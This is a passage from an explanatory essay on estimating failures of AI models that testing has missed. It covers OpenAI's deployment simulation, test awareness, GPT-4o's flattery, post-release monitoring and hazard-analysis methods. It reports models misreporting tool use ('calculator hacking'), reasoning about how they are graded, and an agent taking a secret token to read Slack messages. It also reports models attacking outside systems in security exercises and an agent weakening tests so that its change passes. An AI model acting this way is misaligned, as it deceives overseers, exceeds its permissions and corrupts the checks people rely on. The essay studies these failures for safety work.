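All these methods assume that future inputs come from the same source as the tests. Jones and colleagues studied larger numbers of queries, but not changes in the type of query. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a new model and users may find new uses for it. A developer can reduce this problem by testing on past conversations with real users, though these can't include uses that emerge later.

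The judge also has to detect the failure. If it detects only a share *t* of failures, the bound after *n* clean results is about 3 / (*nt*) instead of 3 / *n*. For a judge that detects half, 10,000 clean responses give a bound of 0.06%. If the judge never detects a certain kind of failure, such as ChatGPT's goblins, *t* is zero and clean results give no bound.

The estimates also can't cover anything that the generator can't produce. If every test is a single question, Good–Turing may correctly give a very low chance that the next question will reveal something new, but that estimate may not hold for longer conversations. A falling estimate can mean that the system has few failures left or that the generator has stopped producing new kinds of tests, and the formula gives the same answer in both cases. Trying a different generator is a simple way to find out which is true.

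The estimates also limit how often unanticipated failures occur (the frequencies *f<sub>i</sub>*), but not how much harm each one does (the severities *s<sub>i</sub>*), and the yearly harm depends on both. The 30,000 failures that the rule of three allows could be misplaced commas or dangerous medical advice. Pal and colleagues suggest weighting each poorly covered situation by its risk. This works if the situations are combinations of known conditions, such as a patient with a rare diagnosis, but nobody can assign a weight to a failure that nobody has imagined.

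If testers can measure severity on a scale, they can estimate how likely the worst results are. Eshra and colleagues did this for language models that write far too much or get stuck repeating themselves, both of which waste computing power. They raise the severity threshold in stages, each time looking for prompts similar to those that passed the previous stage. If a tenth of prompts pass the first threshold, a tenth of those pass the next, and a fifth of those pass the last, the probability of the most severe result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. The estimate can take as few as 200 evaluations.

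The prompts come from an artificial random process, so Eshra and colleagues present the results as a way to compare models, not as estimates of what users will see. The length of an answer is also much easier to measure than the harm it does.

### The case that a long search shows little

Hamlet and Taylor, the critics of partition testing, argued that no amount of testing without a failure gives any confidence that a program is free of faults. They are right that 3 / *n* never reaches zero, but a tester may need to show only that users will rarely encounter a fault.

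Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, makes the stronger claim that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is essentially unlimited. The paper draws on Rice's theorem, which shows that if a property depends on what a program does and only some programs have it, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has it. No method can therefore list every vulnerability in every program. Spring concludes that organisations should concentrate on distributing repairs quickly and building systems that can withstand attacks, instead of trying to find every flaw.

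The theorem gives this conclusion limited support, because it rules out a method that works for all programs but doesn't show that any particular program has an unlimited number of flaws. A program could also have an unlimited number of flaws and still be reliable, if nearly all of them were too rare to matter. An unlimited number would be compatible with the species estimates, since Chao's formula gives only a minimum and Good–Turing doesn't estimate the number of flaws.

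Spring's advice is more convincing for systems that people attack deliberately, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. If the five million automated runs of FFmpeg's faulty line had been independent trials, the rule of three would have put the chance of triggering the failure below about one in 1.7 million per run. That estimate may well have been correct for the inputs used in those runs, but it didn't limit the risk from someone who found the flaw by reading the code.

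## Testing a new model on real past conversations

An estimate of what testing has missed applies only to inputs similar to those tested, so testers want their tests to resemble real use. AI companies have many realistic inputs because they store people's conversations with earlier models. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method it calls deployment simulation, which tests an unreleased model on these conversations.

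### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI follow five steps:

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with an existing model. They keep each conversation up to that message and remove everything after it.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers don't yet track.
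4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, settle the judge's instructions for each kind, and measure how often each one occurs. These rates are their forecast.
5. If OpenAI releases the model, they run the same judge on its real conversations and check the forecast.

This search can produce failures that nobody has imagined. Most automated red-teaming starts with a person choosing categories, principles or seed instructions. Here the situations come from users' past conversations, and they include many that no tester would think to write. The new model writes its own reply, so it can fail even where the old conversation contained no failure. Covering more situations takes more computing power but no new ideas. Abstractive red-teaming uses less computing power to search natural requests, but it looks only for violations of chosen principles.

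Deployment simulation still depends on the audit to detect a new kind of failure. The simulation also covers only part of real use. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The judge looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts.

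Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual hard prompts, which are real requests that made earlier models misbehave. They tested both methods on 27 cases, covering nine kinds of harmful content across three model changes. In 13 of these cases, the real rate of the harmful content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases the gap was smaller, with the simulation correct in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

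Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to any of the extremism prompts, so those prompts couldn't show a change in either direction. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. New extremism prompts might therefore close much of the gap, although the simulation detected the changes without anyone having to write prompts.

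The simulation also forecasts how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool did | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
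| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation's predictions were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse.

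The simulation was closer to the actual rate than the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI emphasises these cases because large changes matter most when it decides whether to release a model. However, choosing only these cases guarantees that the assumption of no change is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change this much. The simulation is probably more useful as a warning of large changes than as a precise measurement.

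The test was also less strict than a forecast made entirely before release. Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts in March 2026, then improved the simulation and replaced those forecasts in April, after the release but before looking at the results. They later found two errors in the figures they were comparing against and corrected both, although each correction made the simulation look worse.

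### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. This behavior was 21 times as common as predicted. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during these releases.

The audit would have caught the habit in a simulation of GPT-5.1, which is encouraging because a list of familiar harms would probably have left it out.

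The audit had many chances to notice calculator hacking. OpenAI reports that calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. That rate was higher than GPT-5.4's rate of inventing facts, so 200,000 simulated replies would probably contain more than 600 examples. An audit with only a 1% chance of noticing each example would almost certainly notice at least one of 600, but would have about a 10% chance of noticing at least one of ten. Catching calculator hacking therefore does little to support the researchers' assumption that ten examples are always enough.

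The bad forecast for GPT-5.4 is a further reason for caution, because an inaccurate simulation can lead testers to miss a new failure as well as misjudge how common it is. If calculator hacking had been new in that model, 200,000 replies would have contained about 70 examples at the real rate, but three or four at the simulated rate.

To find the source of the error, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so the cause was mainly differences between the simulated and real environments, and much less changes in what users asked. They suspect the main problem was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed that software. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two environments had matched perfectly.

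### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Another advantage of realistic conversations is that models rarely mistake them for tests. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also checked the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor it.

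| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against people's wishes) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating to earn a better score | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench, a test of coding | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

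The detector classified 98.9–100% of the runs from each ordinary evaluation as tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the mistakes were mostly understandable, because many of those conversations involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

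A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it during the task. GPT-5.2 classified every SWE-bench run as a test but never mentioned an alignment test during those runs. The detector's near-perfect score therefore doesn't show that every ordinary evaluation is invalid. The metagaming figures are more worrying because that reasoning appeared without anyone asking for it.

A deep, hand-built test can be badly misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves 5% of the time when it believes a situation is real, and never when it believes it is in a test. If it recognises the test in 90% of runs, the tester will measure a rate of 0.5%. Repeating the test 10,000 times makes this figure more precise, but it will still be a tenth of the rate in situations the model believes are real.

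An artificial test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, as when Gemini models committed sabotage while apparently playing along with a story. A tester who studies one artificial situation closely may therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger.

This problem appears to be growing. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn reported that one model's awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late stages of one training run. In 2026, OpenAI reported that such awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests. Starting from real conversations removes many signs of a test, but simulations of AI agents can introduce others.

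### Simulating an agent's tools

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs or contact other services. By the time researchers replay the task, the files and services may have changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live versions would be dangerous because the model could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the tools' responses instead. They gave it several sources to work from:

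- the record of the original task
- a copy of the code as it was at the time
- a database of earlier tool responses
- read-only access to some online services

They tested the result on coding tasks by OpenAI staff. A judge saw a real run and a simulated run and had to pick the real one. Without the extra sources, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

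OpenAI later used this method for a much stronger model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI simulated 54,218 past coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour. In one of Astra's flagged runs, a user asked about duplicate notifications, and the model took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Although Astra had fewer flags overall, it had more than Sol for searching for credentials.

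Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of its simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks. The judge picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers the judge's picks a better measure of realism than the awareness rate, because several different models produced the original runs.

When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness of being tested explains the improvement, although a model can recognise a test without saying so. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which is a problem for this method because the judge relied on that reasoning to identify misaligned behaviour.

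Even so, the simulation was probably more realistic than many hand-built tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran Astra in six artificial environments and found that its reasoning mentioned being tested in 41–51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

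### What past conversations leave out

OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure misbehaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service with a billion messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times daily. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of a million.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling. This would help with known dangers, but it is harder to apply to an unanticipated failure because nobody knows which conversations to favour.

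Old conversations also reflect what the old model could do. People rarely ask a chatbot to run a project for a week if they know it will lose track after an hour. When a new model can do it, they start asking, but the stored conversations contain few such requests. The forecasts stayed reasonably accurate when users moved from one GPT-5 model to the next, but Williams and colleagues warn that this doesn't show how accurate they would be after a sudden change in what a model can do.

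The simulation replaces only one reply, which limits what it can show about long conversations. For example, a new model might gradually encourage a user's delusions over twenty messages. Even in a past conversation of that length, the old model wrote all the earlier replies, so the conversation may have stayed sensible until the new model's turn. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates, but those estimates were for known kinds of misbehaviour.

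Hand-built tests are still necessary for situations that are rare, new or dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute built one for Astra after other models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercise was difficult and internet access seemed to be on by accident, but language models simulated everything Astra could reach. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

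Replaying ordinary coding tasks would probably never produce that situation. But the institute could write the test only because similar incidents had already happened. The institute also doesn't know how much Astra's behaviour depended on suspecting it was in a simulation, so the test shows that the danger exists but not how likely it is in real use.

### Using public conversations

Normally, only the company that runs a chatbot can use its private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who used ChatGPT for free and agreed to share their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations.

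WildChat worked better than its age would suggest. Williams and colleagues report that predictions from WildChat for three GPT-5 models were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing GPT-5.1 on WildChat produced calculator hacking at about the real rate, so an outside auditor with access to the model could have found it too. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the judge increased the average error only somewhat.

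Sheahan and Carroll found that forecast errors were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents as for other kinds. Claiming to have finished a task is one example of this agent-related misbehaviour. About two thirds of the conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Conversations this short can provide little evidence about an agent that works for hours.

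Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models had published Petri scores, and the two methods agreed on which model was better in 53 of the 55 pairs. This is surprising, because Petri generates long scenarios designed to bring out serious misbehaviour, while WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats.

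One explanation is that a model's everyday behaviour predicts how it will act when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest the more cautious explanation that common faults, such as making things up, largely determine the overall Petri scores. In that case, the agreement is little evidence about rare and dangerous failures, and a model could have them and still get a good overall score from either method. The researchers don't know which explanation is right.

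### How a test with real users missed GPT-4o's flattery

Before fully releasing its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI tested it on a small number of real users. This test was more realistic than any simulation, and the users could respond to the new model over whole conversations. OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those for the existing model. By its account, the results looked good, as did most of the prepared evaluations, especially those of the model's behaviour.

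Each part of the update had also looked beneficial on its own. One part rewarded the model in training for replies that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this effect.

The user trial was probably broad enough to produce many flattering replies, but it judged them by users' approval, and people often approve of flattery. A larger trial would have given OpenAI more confidence in the wrong conclusion. The evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

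OpenAI's expert testers came closest to noticing the problem. They talked to the model at length in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some felt that the model was slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI later called launching the update despite these doubts the wrong decision.

This is evidence that close, open-ended attention can pick up something that broad measurements miss. But it is a single case, and OpenAI described it after knowing the outcome. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If testers have doubts about every update, those doubts are little help in deciding what to release.

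Deployment simulation might have caught the flattery, since people ask for advice or approval in many past conversations. A judge reading one reply at a time could still have mistaken flattery for ordinary warmth. Comparing the new model's replies with the old model's replies to the same messages would have been more likely to reveal it, because the change in tone would have appeared across thousands of conversations.

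After the episode, OpenAI decided that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch even when the measurements looked good. It added tests for flattery and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early and comment on them directly. The company also admitted that it had not focused enough on the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had become much more common over the previous year and made flattery more harmful.

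### What monitoring after release can add

OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday, and by Sunday early use had shown that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, a process that took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a fault could reach many of them within a few days.

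Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) wrote *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. They explain that monitoring can add to testing by checking whether a system works as expected in real conditions, tracking outputs that nobody foresaw, and revealing unexpected consequences when people use the system in new ways. Developers can then turn what they find into tests for the next model.

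Monitoring covers much of what deployment simulation leaves out, including users' reactions to the new model, their new uses for it and the real behaviour of its tools. It also has a far larger sample. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages will happen about 100 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages daily.

Finding those 100 cases among a judge's false alarms is a separate problem. Developers often have no correct answers to compare with the system's outputs, or get them only after a long delay. User feedback is also unreliable. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. GPT-4o's users had the opposite bias and tended to reward replies that pleased them.

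It is also difficult to decide when a change is large enough to investigate. Williams and colleagues found that a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's release than between successive models, though OpenAI's updates may explain some of this. An alarm that responds to every small rise would go off constantly, while a less sensitive one could miss a new failure that is still rare.

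Rao and colleagues cite the concern that a system could do a little damage to thousands of people that no one could observe in any individual case. Businesses that build products on a model may see failures that its developer doesn't, and have little incentive to report them. Privacy rules can prevent them from sharing the records even if they want to.

The NIST report collects experts' views and published research but doesn't measure how many failures monitoring catches. The case for monitoring is strongest when a company can reverse a failure quickly and the early harm is small. It is much weaker when a failure does permanent damage the first time, as it did for the user who could report the spreadsheet macro only after it had deleted everything.

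## Finding hazards by analysing how a system could fail

Engineers who build aircraft, trains and chemical plants can't wait for monitoring to reveal a failure, because the first one may kill people. So they rely partly on hazard analysis, which starts from a system's design.

A small example shows how three of these methods work. Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent edit the code of its live website:

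1. A programmer gives the agent a task.
2. The agent changes the code.
3. A set of automatic tests checks the change.
4. A human reviewer approves or rejects it.
5. A deployment program installs approved changes on the live site.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst writes down what each part of the system is for, how it could fail and what the failure would do to the whole system. The analyst then scores how severe the effect is, how likely the failure is and how hard it would be to detect, and multiplies the three scores to get the failure's priority.

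| Part | How it could fail | Effect | Severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Deletes code that another page needs | Customers can't pay | 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 |
| Tests | Report a pass without running | The reviewer sees faulty changes marked as sound | 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 |
| Reviewer | Approves without reading | Faulty changes go live | 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 |
| Deployment program | Installs the wrong version | The site runs code that nobody approved | 5 × 1 × 4 = 20 |

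The advantage of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is that it covers every part of a system. Few people worried about an AI agent would think to ask what happens if the deployment program picks the wrong file.

The scores are guesses, though, and multiplying them can rank a catastrophic failure below a moderate one. A failure that is catastrophic, very unlikely and very hard to detect scores 5 × 1 × 5 = 25, while one rated 3 on every scale scores 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. A team that works down the list may run out of time before it reaches the catastrophic failure. Another limitation, which Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) point out in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, is that FMEA considers only one cause of each effect at a time.

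### HAZOP

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the designers intended and looks for ways the system could depart from it. A team of five or six people usually does this together. They take each step in turn and apply a list of guide words to it. For the step in which the agent changes the code, the results might look like this:

| Guide word | Departure from the intended design |
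|---|---|
| No | The agent says it has finished but has changed nothing |
| More | It changes files that have nothing to do with the task |
| Less | It changes the code but not the database that the code relies on |
| Late | It finishes after a colleague has edited the same file, and overwrites the colleague's work |
| Other than | It rewrites a test so that the test passes |

The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each departure. The guide words help people think beyond their usual worries. Most people would ask whether the agent's change is right or wrong, but "late" prompts them to consider a correct change that arrives at a bad time. "Other than" helps much less, since almost anything could go in that row.

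### STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has been developing since 2004, starts from the harm. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

1. The analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst conditions. For the shop, a loss might be a leak of customers' data, and the hazard a live site running unsafe code.
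2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with which commands and on the basis of what feedback.
3. For every command, which STPA calls a control action, they ask how it could be unsafe.
4. They work out what could cause each unsafe action.

Stage 3 covers four possibilities. For the reviewer's approval of a change, they might be:

| The approval is | How this could be unsafe |
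|---|---|
| Missing | An urgent security repair waits while attackers use the flaw |
| Given | The reviewer approves a faulty change because it passed the tests |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The agent edits the code again after the approval and before deployment |
| In force for too long or too short a time | An approval meant for one change also lets later ones through |

In stage 4, the analysts ask why a faulty change might pass the tests. Suppose the programmer told the agent to make all the tests pass, and the agent has permission to edit them. The agent weakens a test that its change would have failed. The tests run correctly and report a pass, and the reviewer reasonably trusts the result. The agent has followed its instructions, and no part has broken down. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* emphasises accidents of this kind, in which the parts interact unsafely even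 if none has failed. The shop can prevent this one by stopping the agent from editing tests.

An FMEA could find the same problem if the analyst thought of weakening a test as a way the agent could fail, but nothing in the FMEA table suggests it. STPA, by contrast, leads the analyst to ask what the reviewer's decision depends on.

### Where imagination still comes in

These methods give analysts a set of boxes to fill in, but the analysts still have to work out what to write in them. A shop with ten control actions has 40 boxes at stage 3 of STPA, and a tired team could fill most of them with "the agent makes a mistake".

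The analysts also have to decide what the system includes. If they leave the payment company out of the diagram, no later step will add it. Similarly, a team that lists only lost sales and leaked data as losses will probably not discover that the agent's changes have made the site unusable for blind customers.

The methods are therefore best at finding unknown triggers for harms that somebody has named, and dangerous settings, because the diagram can include the system's surroundings. They can help with unknown kinds of failure if the analysts describe the losses broadly. For example, "harm to people outside the company" covers many behaviours nobody has thought of, and a barrier against that loss may work against all of them.

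### What different methods find in the same system

The *STPA Handbook* claims that STPA can identify, early in development, "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously found only once a system was in use. Few studies have tested this by applying several methods to one system, and those that have are small.

Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, with 30 different hazards in total. They report that both methods found 13 of these, while 9 were found only by STPA and 8 only by FMEA. But two of STPA's hazards were broad enough to match two of FMEA's each, so the 13 shared hazards on FMEA's list correspond to only 11 on STPA's, which leaves 11 unique to STPA rather than 9.

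A team that used either method alone would have missed about a third of the combined list, which was probably incomplete too. An ecologist who caught 22 species with one trap and 19 with another, with 11 caught in both, would estimate a total of 22 × 19 / 11 = 38 species, eight more than the 30 caught. The same reasoning suggests that both methods missed about eight hazards.

That estimate assumes that the methods miss hazards independently, and they may not. Neither found any hazards involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input, but that explanation is not very convincing, since the system's first response to danger is to warn a human driver. STPA did find more detailed causes than the other method, especially for delayed or missing signals between parts. Sulaman and colleagues attribute this to STPA's standard questions about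 each command.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2016) gives some evidence on how much teams differ. Three groups of seven students analysed software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. They used FMEA, STPA and fault tree analysis, which starts from a known accident and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Each group used each method once, on a different system each time, and wrote safety requirements for the software. The researchers sorted the requirements into types, such as requirements about a missing input or a wrong output.

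| Method | Share of all the requirements reported | Share of types covered, on average | Lowest and highest share of types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 30% and 60% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 50% and 80% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 60% and 80% | 116 minutes |

The lowest and highest shares are calculated from the averages, medians and spreads that the researchers reported. One group's fault trees covered twice as many types as another's, and the best result with fault trees equalled the worst with STPA. Some of this variation comes from differences between the systems, because no two groups used the same method on the same system. Even so, an organisation shouldn't assume that a second team would produce the same list as the first.

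STPA's lead is smaller than it looks. The first column adds up to 100% because STPA's 44% is a share of the requirements the students produced, not of all the requirements that existed. STPA also took longer, so it produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA in total but only about 10% more per minute. The participants had little experience of safety analysis, and the count doesn't show whether the extra requirements would have prevented serious accidents.

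Other comparisons favour STPA more clearly. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* describes one by Leveson and colleagues, in which STPA found hazards in an aircraft's wheel brakes that the aviation industry's standard process had left out, particularly ones involving software and people. Leveson developed STPA, so she is not a neutral judge of it, but Teikari's 2014 review for the Finnish research centre VTT also reported that STPA had found faults in some systems that older methods had missed. The evidence suggests that STPA is a useful addition to the other methods but not that it can replace them, since only FMEA found eight of the 30 hazards in the collision system.

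### Analyses of AI systems

According to Mylius, leading AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius applied STPA to an agent much like the shop's. This agent helps an AI company's researchers, can read and write the company's code, and can browse the web, but nobody knows whether it is trustworthy.

The analysis started from a threat that other researchers had already described, the leak of the company's secrets. It listed 18 hazards and traced one of them to possible causes. For example, the company resets the agent's memory between tasks, partly so that the agent can't carry a plan from one to the next. But the agent is also allowed to save files, and could use them to leave itself information. A tester who examined the reset and the file store separately might find that both worked as intended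 and miss the problem.

Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. That is plausible, but a count of the causes that an unstructured analysis of the same agent did miss would be stronger evidence. Mylius cites better evidence from a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an existing service. They judged that the same analysis done earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". They already knew about those incidents, and hindsight makes it easier to believe that an analysis would have prevented them.

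Five months of part-time work is not much for a large company, but an AI product may change several times in that period. Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) raises the objection that a tool that helps judge safety is itself part of the safety system. The researchers therefore ran STPA on their own tool, treating the language model, the program that checks its output, a voting step and the engineer on call as controllers that could each act unsafely. They had several advanced models use the tool to analyse its own design.

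This is a sensible precaution, but models with similar training may overlook the same hazards. Voting could also discard a hazard that only one model suggested. If the aim is to find failures that nobody has thought of, a person should probably read the suggestions that lost the vote.

### How far testing alone would have to go

Self-driving cars show why engineers accept the work that analysis takes. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, applied to miles instead of responses, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

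This result holds only if there are no deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles of driving it would take to measure the cars' death rate to within 20%. That requires about 96 deaths. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, so a few million miles without one would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

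Companies can now drive these distances, but mostly by putting cars into service. Waymo reports that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers on the roads where they drove. But it came too late to inform the decision to let the first cars carry passengers, and a company that substantially changes its software can't simply assume that the earlier miles show the new version is safe.

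### How ISO 21448 combines analysis with testing

ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard, covers systems that can be dangerous even when nothing in them is broken. A 2021 draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* gives the example of a person who opens a car door and unintentionally blocks a sensor's view. The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas. For a car that brakes automatically in an emergency, they might contain the following:

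| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car brakes for a stopped lorry in daylight | Engineers know that low sun can blind the camera |
| **Unknown** | The car copes with a road layout that nobody has considered | A metal plate on a bridge makes the car brake hard in fast traffic, and nobody has noticed |

In *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain that the size of each area represents the number of scenarios, not the risk.

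The work alternates between analysis and testing:

1. Engineers analyse the design to identify hazards, weaknesses and the conditions that could trigger them. The draft has an annex on using STPA for this. Each scenario they find moves from unknown to known.
2. They change the design, or restrict where the car may use the function, until the known scenarios are safe enough.
3. They test the known scenarios directly.
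4. They look for unknown ones by varying conditions and driving on real roads, and estimate the risk that remains.
5. After release, they monitor the cars. A newly discovered hazard can send them back to the analysis.

Analysis can also reduce the amount of driving in step 4. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of a car that brakes when it shouldn't and could be hit from behind. If *A* is the highest acceptable rate of such collisions per kilometre, the rule of three requires the car to drive about 3 / *A* kilometres without braking unnecessarily, or about 30 million kilometres if the acceptable rate is one collision in 10 million kilometres.

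But most unnecessary braking does no harm. Suppose analysis shows that another car is close behind in one case out of ten, and that its driver fails to stop in time in a tenth of those cases. Then only one unnecessary braking in 100 causes a collision, so the acceptable rate of unnecessary braking is 100 times as high, and the required distance falls to about 300,000 kilometres.

The saving is only as reliable as the two estimates. If another car is actually close behind half the time, a car that just meets the relaxed standard will cause five times the acceptable number of collisions. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing, including this one, and concluded that none could fully replace it. The car also fails the test if it brakes unnecessarily even once, and the engineers can't change that result by driving further.

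Birkemeyer and colleagues count 16 methods that the standard suggests for judging the remaining risk, so engineers have considerable freedom in how they judge it. AI developers could borrow the approach, but they would find it harder to choose *A*. Traffic statistics show how often human drivers run into the car in front, but there is no obvious equivalent for deciding how often a chatbot may encourage a delusion.

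### The open network in Anthropic's security tests

The cybersecurity exercises in which Claude models broke into real organisations are a useful case for these methods, because the setting was faulty and the model also behaved badly. Anthropic counted four incidents in seven runs, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions wrongly said there was no internet access and didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack.

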